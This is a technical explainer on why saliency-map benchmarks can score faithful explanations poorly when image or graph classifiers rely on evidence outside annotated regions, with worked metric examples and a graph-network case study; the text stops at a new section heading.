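# When explanation benchmarks mark correct model reasoning as wrong: saliency ground truths and unannotated features

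## What does a saliency benchmark count as a correct explanation?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "dog", "bicycle" or "tumour". Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a picture got a particular label. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have built methods that partly explain this. For images, the usual method is a saliency map, also called a heatmap or feature attribution, which gives each pixel a score meant to show how much it contributed to the model's output. The same idea works for the words of a text or the nodes of a graph.

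Two saliency methods can produce quite different maps for the same model and picture, so researchers need a way to grade them, such as a saliency benchmark. The benchmark's makers collect inputs, mark in advance the part of each input that counts as the correct explanation (the annotation), and score a method by how well its maps agree with that part. But a model can reach the right label from good evidence that nobody marked. A map that accurately shows this evidence gets a low score, and a reader of the results table will conclude that the explanation is bad.

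### One photograph

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about six million web images to predict some 18,000 tags, then drew maps for several tags on a photograph of two adults and a child. The map for "couple" covers the two adults, while the map for "father" lies mostly on the child. Zhang and colleagues read this as information about the classifier, which seems to rely heavily on the presence of a child to predict "father".

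Suppose a benchmark maker asks someone to outline the part of the photograph that shows a father. Almost anyone would outline the man. That outline becomes the annotation, stored as a mask (a yes or no for every pixel). The "father" map falls mostly outside the mask, so it scores poorly even if the network tagged the photograph correctly and the map describes the network correctly.

### The scores, on nine cells

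A made-up version of the photograph, with nine cells instead of thousands of pixels, shows how the common scores work. The man stands on the left and the child at the lower right. Each number is the attribution $E_i$ that a map gives to cell $i$, and the numbers add up to 20.

| Man | Gap | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 (child) |
| 1 | 0 | 7 (child) |

The mask $M$ consists of the three cells on the left.

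The *pointing game*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses only the cell with the highest attribution. The map scores a hit if that cell lies inside the mask, and the benchmark score is the share of images with a hit. Here the highest value, 7, is on the child, so the map scores a miss.

*Intersection over union* (IoU) compares areas. The evaluator picks a threshold $\theta$, keeps the set $B$ of cells whose attribution exceeds it, and computes

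$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}.$$

With $\theta = 3.5$, the set $B$ contains the cells with values 4, 5 and 7. One of them is in the mask, and $B$ and the mask together cover five cells, so the IoU is 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 2 adds the cell with value 3, which is also in the mask, and raises the IoU to 0.40 even though the map hasn't changed.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that IoU rewards maps that fill the whole object, when a classifier may need only a part of it. They propose two scores that need no threshold. *Mass accuracy* is the share of all attribution that falls inside the mask:

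$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} E_i}{\sum_i E_i} = \frac{4+3+1}{20} = 0.40.$$

*Rank accuracy* is the fraction of the $K$ highest cells that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of cells in the mask. The top three cells here hold 7, 5 and 4, and only the 4 is on the man, so the rank accuracy is 1/3.

For graphs and texts, where the parts are nodes or tokens (words or pieces of words), evaluators often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked item has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half. Writing $U$ for the unmarked items,

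$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|M|\,|U|} \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{j \in U} \left( \mathbf{1}[E_i > E_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[E_i = E_j] \right).$$

Pairing each of the three marked cells with each of the six unmarked cells gives 18 pairs. Every marked cell scores higher than the four zeros but lower than the child's two cells, so the marked cell scores higher in 12 of the 18 pairs, or 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5.

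The map fails completely on the pointing game but scores somewhat better than chance on AUROC. Redrawing the mask changes the result more than switching metrics does. If the annotator had outlined the man and the child together, the same map would have scored as follows.

| Score | Mask on the man | Mask on man and child |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0 | 1 |
| IoU (threshold 3.5) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
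| Mass accuracy | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 1.00 |

High scores also need careful interpretation. Arras and colleagues point out that a rule that always picks the centre of the image, without using the model at all, does well at the pointing game because photographers tend to put the object there.

### From finding objects to grading explanations

The practice of scoring saliency maps against object outlines comes from object localisation, a computer vision task in which a system draws a box around the object it has named. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed each pixel's saliency from the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the pixel's value would change the class score. They expected the pixels with large gradients to coincide with the object, and they used the maps to draw boxes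 in that year's ImageNet localisation contest. The boxes were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which was respectable for a network trained only on labels, without any boxes. Because a map might pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, they added a colour-based segmentation step to extend the region to the rest of it.

Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps as a means of producing bounding boxes. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), which introduced the widely used class activation maps, also reported its results as localisation on ImageNet. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) later listed localisation as a possible metric for the maps themselves, with the object's position serving as the correct answer for an explanation.

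Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) had already warned against this in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, a preprint that later authors cite with the date 2016. They wrote that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and "is not a segmentation mask". They explained that an object's context can be evidence for its label. For example, if something hides a bicycle's wheels and handlebar, a classifier may recognize the bicycle from the cyclist. They added that the absence of something can also be evidence, and that some evidence, such as the overall statistics of an image, has no specific location.

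Scoring a map against an object mask therefore assumes that a model which gets the label right must have used the evidence people marked. Arras and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for localisation tests and say that nobody can guarantee it for real photographs. They cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. The assumption has some support. In the experience of Samek and colleagues, heatmaps look more intuitive as classifiers get more accurate, and a well-trained network probably uses the dog more often than not when it predicts "dog". But this is a tendency across models and images, and a benchmark applies the assumption to every image.

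### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Papers on this subject use "ground truth" to mean at least three different things, and much of the confusion about scores comes from switching between these meanings.

One kind of ground truth is the region of an image that people marked. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembled eight image datasets of this kind. For lung scans, up to four radiologists outlined each nodule, and the benchmark keeps the region that at least half of them agreed on. For three of the datasets (pets, actions and everyday objects), no one marked an explanation as such, so the benchmark uses the outline of the foreground as a proxy for what a person would have pointed to.

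Some benchmarks define the correct explanation by what generated the label in the data. In a synthetic dataset, the makers wrote the rule that produces the answer, so they know which parts of the input it uses. They may still have to choose which parts to count as relevant. Arras and colleagues use computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes with questions about them, and a short program computes each answer. For the more complex questions, they found no unique way to define which objects were relevant, so they supplied several masks. For one question whose answer depends on a small brown sphere, the narrowest mask contains only the sphere, a wider one adds the other small objects, and an even wider one includes a large purple cylinder that the program had selected in an intermediate step.

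The remaining meaning is what the model relies on: the features that change its output when someone changes them, whether or not anyone marked them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate this from the data-generating sense and define it by intervention. If $f(x)$ is the model's score for input $x$, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same input with component $S_j$ removed, the importance of that component is

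$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

Suppose the score for "father" is 0.90, falls to 0.45 when someone paints out the child, and falls to 0.60 when someone paints out the man instead. The child then has importance 0.45 and the man 0.30, a ratio of three to two. The map on the nine cells gave them 12 and 8, which is the same ratio. By this standard the map is right, even if the model should not rely on the child. But removing someone from the photograph leaves a hole that has to be filled, and the filling can produce an image unlike any in the training data, so that part of the change in score comes from the filling. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use synthetic data for this reason.

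### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it shows what the model relies on. Benchmarks treat plausibility as agreement with the annotation, which is narrower than convincing a person. Someone who sees the "father" map highlight the child may well find it convincing, although it misses the mask.

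Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human annotations at all, because an explanation method has to work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. When a classifier calls a cat a dog, an outline of the cat shows what the classifier should have used rather than what it used. They also describe an imaginary method that highlights random content words when a text model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

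A method can also score well on one of the two qualities and poorly on the other. *Saliency-Bench* reports both, measuring faithfulness with the insertion test, which starts from a blank image, adds pixels in the order of their attribution, and tracks how quickly the model's confidence in its label rises. On photographs of natural and urban scenes, with the standard network ResNet-18, the method Grad-CAM hit the mask in 47.8% of pointing games and RISE in only 36.2%. RISE scored higher on insertion, 0.92 to 0.69. The test may favour RISE, because both were introduced in the same paper and both work by showing the model incomplete images, so this result doesn't establish that RISE is the more faithful method. RISE also had the better IoU, 0.54 to 0.37, so two scores computed against the same masks ranked the methods differently.

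This problem has no settled solution. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They note that a true ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was meant to supply. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only measure it through proxies whose results vary with the task and the model. Plausibility is much easier to measure, which probably explains much of its popularity.

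### Good and bad evidence outside the mask

When a faithful map highlights a feature outside the annotation, it matters what that feature is. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real-world use. A decision rule is the way a model gets from input to label. By extension, a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the dataset but not in the setting where the model has to work. Grass, for example, is a shortcut for "cow" because it predicts the label only when cows are photographed in fields.

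A *valid unannotated feature* also lies outside the annotation, but it predicts the label for a reason that holds beyond the dataset. The clearest example, from Samek and colleagues, is a handwritten 3. It differs from an 8 partly in the blank space on its left, where an 8 would have ink. A classifier that checks this space is using evidence that will stay sound for as long as people write digits the way they do, but a mask of the pen strokes leaves the space out. The strokes in the mask are not sufficient to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9, so a saliency map that matched the mask perfectly would poorly explain how anyone recognises the digit.

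Many cases are less clear than the cow or the 3. A child beside a man is evidence that he is a father, but it would mislead a model sorting photographs from a primary school, where most of the men are teachers. Whether the child is a valid feature or a shortcut depends on where the model will be used, and a mask drawn on the photograph doesn't record that. All five scores count attribution on the grass, the blank space or the child as attribution in the wrong place.

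## How can a faithful explanation get a low score?

When someone scores a saliency map against an annotation, four sets of features matter:

- $M$, the annotated features, which someone marked as the correct explanation
- $V$, the features that validly predict the label, whether or not anyone marked them
- $R$, the features the model relies on
- $H$, the features the map highlights

A map is faithful if $H$ matches $R$. The benchmark compares $H$ with $M$ instead, which is a fair substitute only if the model relies on nothing outside $M$. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it rewards the model for correct labels, and any feature that helps can end up in $R$, whether it is inside or outside $M$, valid or a shortcut. Annotators, however, usually mark one part of $V$, often the labeled object. A faithful map shows all of $R$, and the benchmark counts the part outside $M$ as an error.

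### The most a faithful map can score

Let $r_i \geq 0$ be the amount by which the model relies on part $i$ of the input. A perfectly faithful map gives each part an attribution proportional to this, $E_i = c\,r_i$ for some positive constant $c$. Its mass accuracy is then

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} c\,r_i}{\sum_i c\,r_i} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} r_i}{\sum_i r_i} = \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of model reliance inside the mask. This share depends on the model and the mask, so no improvement to the explanation method can raise it. A map that scores above $\rho$ gives the marked region more credit than the model does.

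*Lost in Context* (2024) uses the same ratio to measure how much a classifier depends on the object rather than its surroundings. A value of 0.3 therefore describes the classifier, whereas a benchmark would treat it as a low score for the saliency map.

In an invented example, a classifier labels a photograph "badminton racket". The annotator outlined the racket, which covers 1,000 of the image's 10,000 pixels. The classifier relies 30% on the racket and 70% on a shuttlecock beside it, which covers 100 pixels. The shuttlecock is a valid cue because tennis and squash don't use one. Map A is perfectly faithful. Map B comes from a method that outlines the most prominent object regardless of what the model relies on. It spreads 90% of its attribution evenly over the racket and the rest evenly over everything else.

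| Score | Map A (faithful) | Map B (outlines the racket) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | hit |
| Mass accuracy | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Map A misses in the pointing game because the classifier's reliance is most concentrated on the shuttlecock. If the 70% had come from a large area such as the court, the highest pixel could have been on the racket, which would have counted as a hit. Rank accuracy falls only slightly because the shuttlecock is small and can push at most 100 of the racket's pixels out of the top 1,000.

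"Perfectly faithful" is an idealisation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, so $r_i$ has no single value until someone specifies them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that tests which remove or restore pixels can rank methods differently depending on what replaces the removed pixels, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes accepted measures of faithfulness that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. These problems don't make the mask a valid standard, but they do make figures such as 30% and 70% much harder to measure than to invent.

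### When the less faithful map wins

The ceiling does little harm when it lowers every method's score in proportion. For example, if two methods are faithful except that they scatter 10% and 40% of their attribution over irrelevant background, they score 0.27 and 0.18 on the racket photograph, and the better method still ranks first.

The order reverses when a method's errors favour the marked object. Suppose a method blends the two maps, with weight $\lambda$ on map B. Its mass accuracy is

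$$(1-\lambda)\times 0.3 + \lambda \times 0.9 = 0.3 + 0.6\lambda,$$

so the score rises steadily as the map moves away from the model. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) makes the same point in words: a method that pushes attribution onto the foreground will do better on localisation scores regardless of how the model behaves. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, conclude that the method with the lower localisation score may be the one that explains the model better.

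Some real methods do tend to highlight objects. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it passes back through the network, still showed the outline of a bird after the whole network was random. Maps from Grad-CAM changed a great deal, as they should. In the synthetic scenes of Arras and colleagues, however, Guided Backpropagation was among the methods that performed very well, and Grad-CAM was one of the two worst of ten. This isn't a clean reversal, because Grad-CAM averages away spatial detail and would score badly on small objects even if it highlighted the right general area. But Guided Backpropagation's results show that a method can follow object edges while depending little on the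 model and still earn a good score.

A map that always picks the centre does well on photographs and also works on video. In *READ* (2026), such a control map achieved substantial localisation scores on 300 clips of people handling objects.

### What a high or low score can mean

The score depends on two separate facts: whether the map is faithful, and whether the model relies on the annotation.

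| | Model relies on the annotation | Model relies on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Map is faithful** | High score, deserved | Low score, although the map is right |
| **Map is unfaithful** | Usually a low score, deserved | High score if the map outlines the annotation anyway |

A low score may therefore come from an unfaithful map of a model that uses the marked evidence, or from a faithful map of a model that uses something else. A high score doesn't guarantee that the map is faithful, because an unfaithful map can highlight the marked object when the model relies on something else, or highlight the wrong part of the object, such as a racket's handle when the model relies on its strings.

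A faithful explanation can get an undeserved low score when the model relies on a shortcut, as well as when it relies on a valid feature. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them will look for the cross. A person who sees a saliency map focused on the cross will probably call the map bad, even though it is correct and reveals a serious fault in the model. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that nobody can tell from a single look whether a surprising map reflects a failed explanation or a fault in the model. They call it confirmation bias to grade maps by what people expect to see.

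Brain scans provide a real example of this ambiguity. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to distinguish three types of tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, in which radiologists had outlined the tumours. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94%, yet less than 6% of the Grad-CAM attribution fell on the tumour. Earlier work had found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from non-tumour information, including anatomy and how the slices were selected. The networks may have used such cues, which would put the maps in the undeserved cell. But Grad-CAM maps are computed on a coarse grid and then enlarged, which spreads attribution beyond a small target, and Akter and colleagues don't claim to know which of these explains the low percentage.

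They also trained a second set of networks with an extra objective: flipping or cropping an image should change its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Pointing-game hits rose from 27% to 36% and mass accuracy from 11% to 18%, so a benchmark would rate the explanations as better. Faithfulness tests gave mixed results. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78. The deletion test removes the most highlighted pixels first and rewards a fast fall in confidence; its score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better). A third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both sets of networks. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the variation between the five data splits, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

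### Where the mismatch comes from

The most familiar cause is context, such as the cyclist on a half-hidden bicycle. Domeniconi and colleagues add the example of bird species that a dataset shows only in front of trees. The trees also predict the label, so an outline of the bird can't serve as the correct explanation.

Evidence can also be redundant. If a ship has its name on both the bow and the stern, a classifier needs to read only one, and an annotator may have marked the other. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) points out that comparing an explanation with only one of several correct answers can make the explanation look worse than it is. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls it incorrect to score an explanation against a rationale that the model doesn't use. Redundancy also makes reliance harder to measure. If the model's score is 1 when it can read at least one name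 and 0 otherwise, painting out one name changes nothing, so each name has zero importance when removed alone, even though the prediction depends entirely on the pair.

Interacting regions cause the opposite problem. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on the product of two features, $X_1X_2$. Neither feature predicts anything without the other. If a model's score is 1 when two regions are both present and 0 otherwise, removing either one lowers the score by 1, so the two importances add up to 2. A faithful map would split the credit equally, so if the mask covers only one of the regions, the map's mass accuracy is at most 0.5. A model may also use a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the label by itself but cancels noise in another feature. An annotator looking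 for signs of the label would have no reason to mark it.

Some predictions rest on the absence of something, like the blank space that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how a network that distinguishes pattern A from pattern B can answer "A" by default and switch to "B" only when it finds B. A faithful explanation of an "A" answer would then not highlight pattern A, the region the benchmark marks as correct. Arras and colleagues faced a related difficulty with questions about whether an object exists. If the question is whether the scene contains a shiny sphere, and it contains only shiny cubes, no object corresponds to the answer "no". One of their masks falls back on the last non-empty group of objects that the question's program found, in this case the cubes. This convention is sensible, but the model may not follow it.

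Finally, the marks may be too narrow. A shape is visible only because it contrasts with its surroundings, so pixels just outside an outline can carry as much information as those just inside. Arras and colleagues placed objects close together, often overlapping, partly to stop models from recognising shapes by the empty space around them. To check how much this matters, they also tuned and scored the methods only on questions about colour, whose answers are found only on the object. Accuracy rose by no more than 0.02 for the three best methods, so narrow marks had little effect, at least in these scenes.

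### The blame problem

When an explanation scores badly, the evaluator doesn't know whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the *blame problem* and finds it in almost every kind of evaluation. The makers of a synthetic dataset decide which features are important, but the model may have learned to use others. In one such dataset, the official answer for a cluster of points leaves out their horizontal position, although the trained network's nearest decision boundary depends on it. When evaluators compare explanations with human reasoning, the model may have solved the task in a different way. Tests with randomised weights have the problem too, because a random network may still compute useful features. Mucsányi and colleagues mention that an image network with only its last layer trained, and the rest left random, reaches 4% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000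 classes, where guessing would give 0.1%.

Tests that remove features don't need annotations, but they assume that the model's output on a damaged image is reliable. In one of Akhavan Rahnama's examples, a network identifies an indigo bunting. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, marks the bird's body as important. The network still outputs "bird" when the body is removed, which counts against LIME. He blames this result on the network, whose output he considers an unreliable check on the explanation. But the network may have recognised the bird from what was left, in which case the evidence was redundant and neither the network nor LIME was wrong.

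The racket photograph shows that a low score can also come from the annotation. The classifier is right for a good reason and map A describes that reason correctly, but the mask leaves out the shuttlecock. Other low scores have no single cause. Arras and colleagues found that, on the same network, the plain gradient method had a mean mass accuracy of 0.49 over all correctly answered simple questions but 0.82 when the target object was large. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) reports that models trained with a penalty for using features outside the mask still had maps that showed attribution there, possibly because a filter learned inside the mask also responds to similar patterns elsewhere.

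According to Akhavan Rahnama, only one kind of evaluation escapes the blame problem: taking the correct explanation from a model simple enough to read. A logistic regression, for example, computes the log odds of a class as a sum,

$$\log\frac{P(y=c \mid x)}{P(y \neq c \mid x)} = \sum_m w_m x_m,$$

and each term $w_m x_m$ is the contribution of one feature to one prediction. With weights of 2 and −1 and an input of (0.5, 3), the contributions are 1 and −3, so the second feature matters more here despite its smaller weight. Nobody has to guess what the model learned or mark anything by hand, and an explanation that disagrees with these numbers is wrong about the model.

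This still depends on a convention about where zero is set. A temperature in Celsius contributes nothing at the freezing point of water, but the same temperature in Fahrenheit contributes 32 times the feature's weight, even if the two models make identical predictions. Akhavan Rahnama also concedes that the correct answer needs a separate definition for each class of model, and that the result depends on how one measures similarity to it. His numerical example of this second limit contains an error, since all three of his similarity measures rank the same explanation first, but the point is sound. If the true contributions are 5, 3 and 2, an explanation of 9, 1 and 0 has the order right, while one of 4, 5 and 1 swaps the top two but is half as far from the true values in Euclidean distance.

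The most serious limit he concedes is that people developed these explanation methods for models they cannot read. A method that recovers the terms of a logistic regression may still fail on a deep network, where features interact and there is no list of terms to check the explanation against.

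## Can two models solve one task perfectly for different reasons?

Artificial graphs seem to offer a way around this limit, because they let researchers train a deep network on data with a known answer. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. The usual benchmark starts with a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph, a random graph that grows one node at a time, where new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges. Researchers then attach a small pattern called a *motif*, often a "house", which is a square with a triangle on top and has five nodes and six edges. Because the label depends on the motif, they declare its nodes to be the correct explanation and treat the rest of the graph as filler.

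A network that classifies every new graph correctly may not recognise the motif. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that a rule involving no motif solves three of their four datasets perfectly, and they argue that one of their networks had learned this rule.

### Three networks without a mistake

| Dataset | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | BA graph with a 3×3 grid | BA graph alone |
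| BA2Motif | BA graph with a house | BA graph with a five-node ring |
| GridHouse | BA graph with a grid and a house | BA graph with only one of the two |
| HouseColors | BA graph with a green house | BA graph with a blue house |

HouseColors is the only dataset in which the nodes' own inputs, their colours, are useful. In the other datasets, every node has the same constant input, so a network can use only the connections between nodes.

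Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of graph neural network (GNN) on each dataset. In a GNN, each node has a list of numbers and updates it over several rounds by combining it with its neighbours' lists, which is called message passing. The network then pools all the lists to predict one label for the graph. Two of the networks, GIN and GC, are convolutional and learn separate weights for each round. The third, the graph echo state network (GESN), is recursive and passes messages with fixed random weights, so training changes only its final classifier. The best model of each kind classified every graph in both the training and test sets correctly.

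Fontanesi and colleagues next drew saliency maps over the nodes and computed each map's AUROC against the planted motif. CAM, the graph version of class activation maps, splits the network's output into one contribution per node. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the gradients as the input changes from blank to its actual value. A third method, GNNExplainer, often scored close to a random map, and they set it aside as unreliable.

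On three datasets, the CAM and IG maps for GESN scored only 0.70 to 0.81. Fontanesi and colleagues examined these maps and traced the low scores to another way of solving the task. The degree of a node is the number of edges it has. In each of these datasets, every graph in class 0 has a lower average degree than every graph in class 1, so a network can classify the graphs by average degree alone. Fontanesi and colleagues built a second mask from the nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average, and scored the same maps against it.

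| Dataset | Network | CAM, motif mask | CAM, degree mask | IG, motif mask | IG, degree mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.806 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| | GIN | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.863 | 1.000 |
| | GC | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 0.952 |
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.769 | 1.000 | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| | GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| | GC | 0.843 | 0.965 | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.696 | 1.000 | 0.777 | 0.987 |
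| | GIN | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| | GC | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 1.000 |

The scores for the GESN maps rose from mediocre to perfect or nearly perfect, although neither the maps nor the network had changed. Some of the maps that had scored best now scored much worse. For example, the score of the IG map for GIN on BA2Motif fell from 1.000 to 0.412. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule and that the convolutional networks tended to use the planted one.

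### One extra edge

BA2Motif is small enough to check by hand. Every edge has two ends, so a graph with $N$ nodes and $E$ edges has an average degree of $2E/N$. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge, the one between its shoulders, so a house graph has one more edge than a ring graph of the same size. With 25 nodes, the averages are

$$\frac{2 \times 25}{25} = 2.00 \quad \text{(ring)}, \qquad \frac{2 \times 26}{25} = 2.08 \quad \text{(house)}.$$

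These match the published averages, which are the same for every graph within a class. Applying a threshold of 2.04 therefore classifies every graph correctly without detecting a house.

The edge counts also fit the recipe. A ring has five edges and one more joins it to the random part, which leaves 19 edges for the 20 random nodes. A connected graph with one fewer edge than nodes is a tree, meaning it has no loops, and a BA graph is a tree when each new node is added with a single edge.

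Degree is also the easiest feature for these networks to learn. All the nodes start with the same input, so after one round of message passing they differ only in how many neighbours they have, while recognising a house takes more rounds.

A made-up example shows why a map of the degree rule gets a middling score on the house. Suppose the tree has 13 nodes with one edge, three with two, one with three, and three hubs with more than three, and the tip of the house's roof is joined to a hub. Three of the house's nodes then have three edges and the other two have two. A map that uses each node's degree as its attribution ranks the hubs first, so its AUROC on the degree mask is 1.00. On the house mask it is 0.785, because the house's nodes rank below the hubs but above most of the tree. GESN's maps had similar scores, 1.000 and about 0.77.

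### From a map to a decision rule

We know from the average degrees that two rules solve the task perfectly, so we can't tell from 100% accuracy which one a network has learned. It is less certain that GESN learned the degree rule. Fontanesi and colleagues inferred this from the maps, which works only if the maps are faithful. They didn't alter any graphs to see whether the predictions changed.

The IG maps are weak evidence. On GridHouse, they score 1.000 on the degree mask for both convolutional networks, slightly more than for GESN. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to IG itself, because the gradient tends to favour nodes with many edges when the nodes' inputs carry no information. If so, IG might have highlighted those nodes in GESN too, whatever rule GESN had learned.

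CAM separates the networks better. On all three datasets, its maps fit the degree mask better for GESN and the motif mask better for GIN. The results for GC are mixed, and on BA2Motif both methods' maps for it fit the degree mask better, which doesn't suit a simple division between recursive and convolutional networks. However, a large CAM contribution from a hub doesn't mean that the network relies on the hub alone, because after several rounds of message passing the hub's list of numbers contains information from its neighbours.

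A map can score well on both masks because the masks hardly overlap. If a map of the made-up graph ranks the hubs first, the house next and everything else last, its AUROC is 1.00 on the degree mask and 0.85 on the house mask. GC's CAM maps on BA2Motif scored 0.965 on the degree mask and 0.843 on the house mask, so GC may have used the house as well as the degrees.

HouseColors gives some support to the claim about GESN. Its average degrees run from 2.03 to 2.35 in both classes, so the degree rule is useless there. The GESN maps scored 0.963 and 0.994 on the motif mask. Evidently CAM and IG can find a motif in a GESN when the network has to use one, although the colours may also have made the motif easier to find. However, Fontanesi and colleagues thought of the degree rule after inspecting the maps and then tested it on the same maps, using one selected model of each kind.

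Later work gives more reason for caution about inferring a model's rule from a saliency map. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) found that explanation methods for GNNs often mark unimportant edges as important. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that select part of a graph as their explanation and then classify that part. In one dataset, the label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selecting part of the network can count the reds and blues, then pass on only the violet node if there are more blues and only the green node otherwise. The prediction is correct, but the explanation is a single node that has nothing to do with the task. Azzolin and colleagues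 trained three networks to do this while keeping their accuracy at 99% or more. This result doesn't apply directly to CAM and IG, which produce their maps differently, but it is another case in which a model's high accuracy was no evidence that its explanation was faithful.

The degree rule could be tested directly by adding one edge to the random part of a ring graph from BA2Motif. The graph would then have 26 edges and an average degree of 2.08, but still no house. The prediction should switch to "house" if the network relies on average degree, but not if it recognises houses. The extra edge would also create a loop where no training graph had one, so the experimenter would have to try many positions to check that the network wasn't just reacting to an unfamiliar graph.

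The degree mask is only one possible explanation for a network that uses average degree. The hubs contribute most to the sum of the degrees, but ring graphs have hubs too. Removing any single edge lowers the average by the same 0.08, and a house graph differs from a ring graph by the edge between the shoulders. A map that highlighted only the two shoulders would reasonably explain why the answer was "house" rather than "ring", but it would usually score badly against the degree mask.

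### Is counting edges a shortcut?

The degree rule is valid reasoning if the task is to tell which of the two recipes produced a BA2Motif graph, since the recipes differ by exactly one edge. If the task is to detect houses, the rule is a shortcut, because it fails once someone adds an edge elsewhere. The dataset fits both descriptions of the task. With a cow classifier, one can ask whether it would still work on a photograph taken at a beach, but nobody needs to find houses in BA graphs, so no practical use determines which description is right.

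The rule is more fragile on GridHouse. If the random part is again a tree and one edge joins each motif to it, a graph with only the grid has an average degree of $2 + 6/N$, and a graph with both motifs has $2 + 10/N$. These formulas match the published range for class 1, from 2.34 to 2.50, at 29 and 20 nodes. But a graph with both motifs and 40 nodes would average 2.25, below the 2.30 of a 20-node graph with only the grid. The degree rule works here only because the graphs are all about the same size, so it could fairly be called a shortcut even for telling the recipes apart.

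Models also learn counting rules from real data. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built a GNN whose reasoning people can read. Each node is in one of a few states, which it updates by counting its neighbours in each state. After training, they replaced the small neural networks inside with decision trees. On PROTEINS, where the task is to recognise enzymes, the resulting rule counts the nodes that stand for certain chemical structures, ignoring how they are connected, and predicts an enzyme if there aren't too many. Müller and colleagues note that simple counting was already known to beat ordinary GNNs on this dataset. Biologists would have to judge whether the count reflects real biology or a quirk of the dataset, because explanation scores don't measure that.

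### When part of a motif is enough

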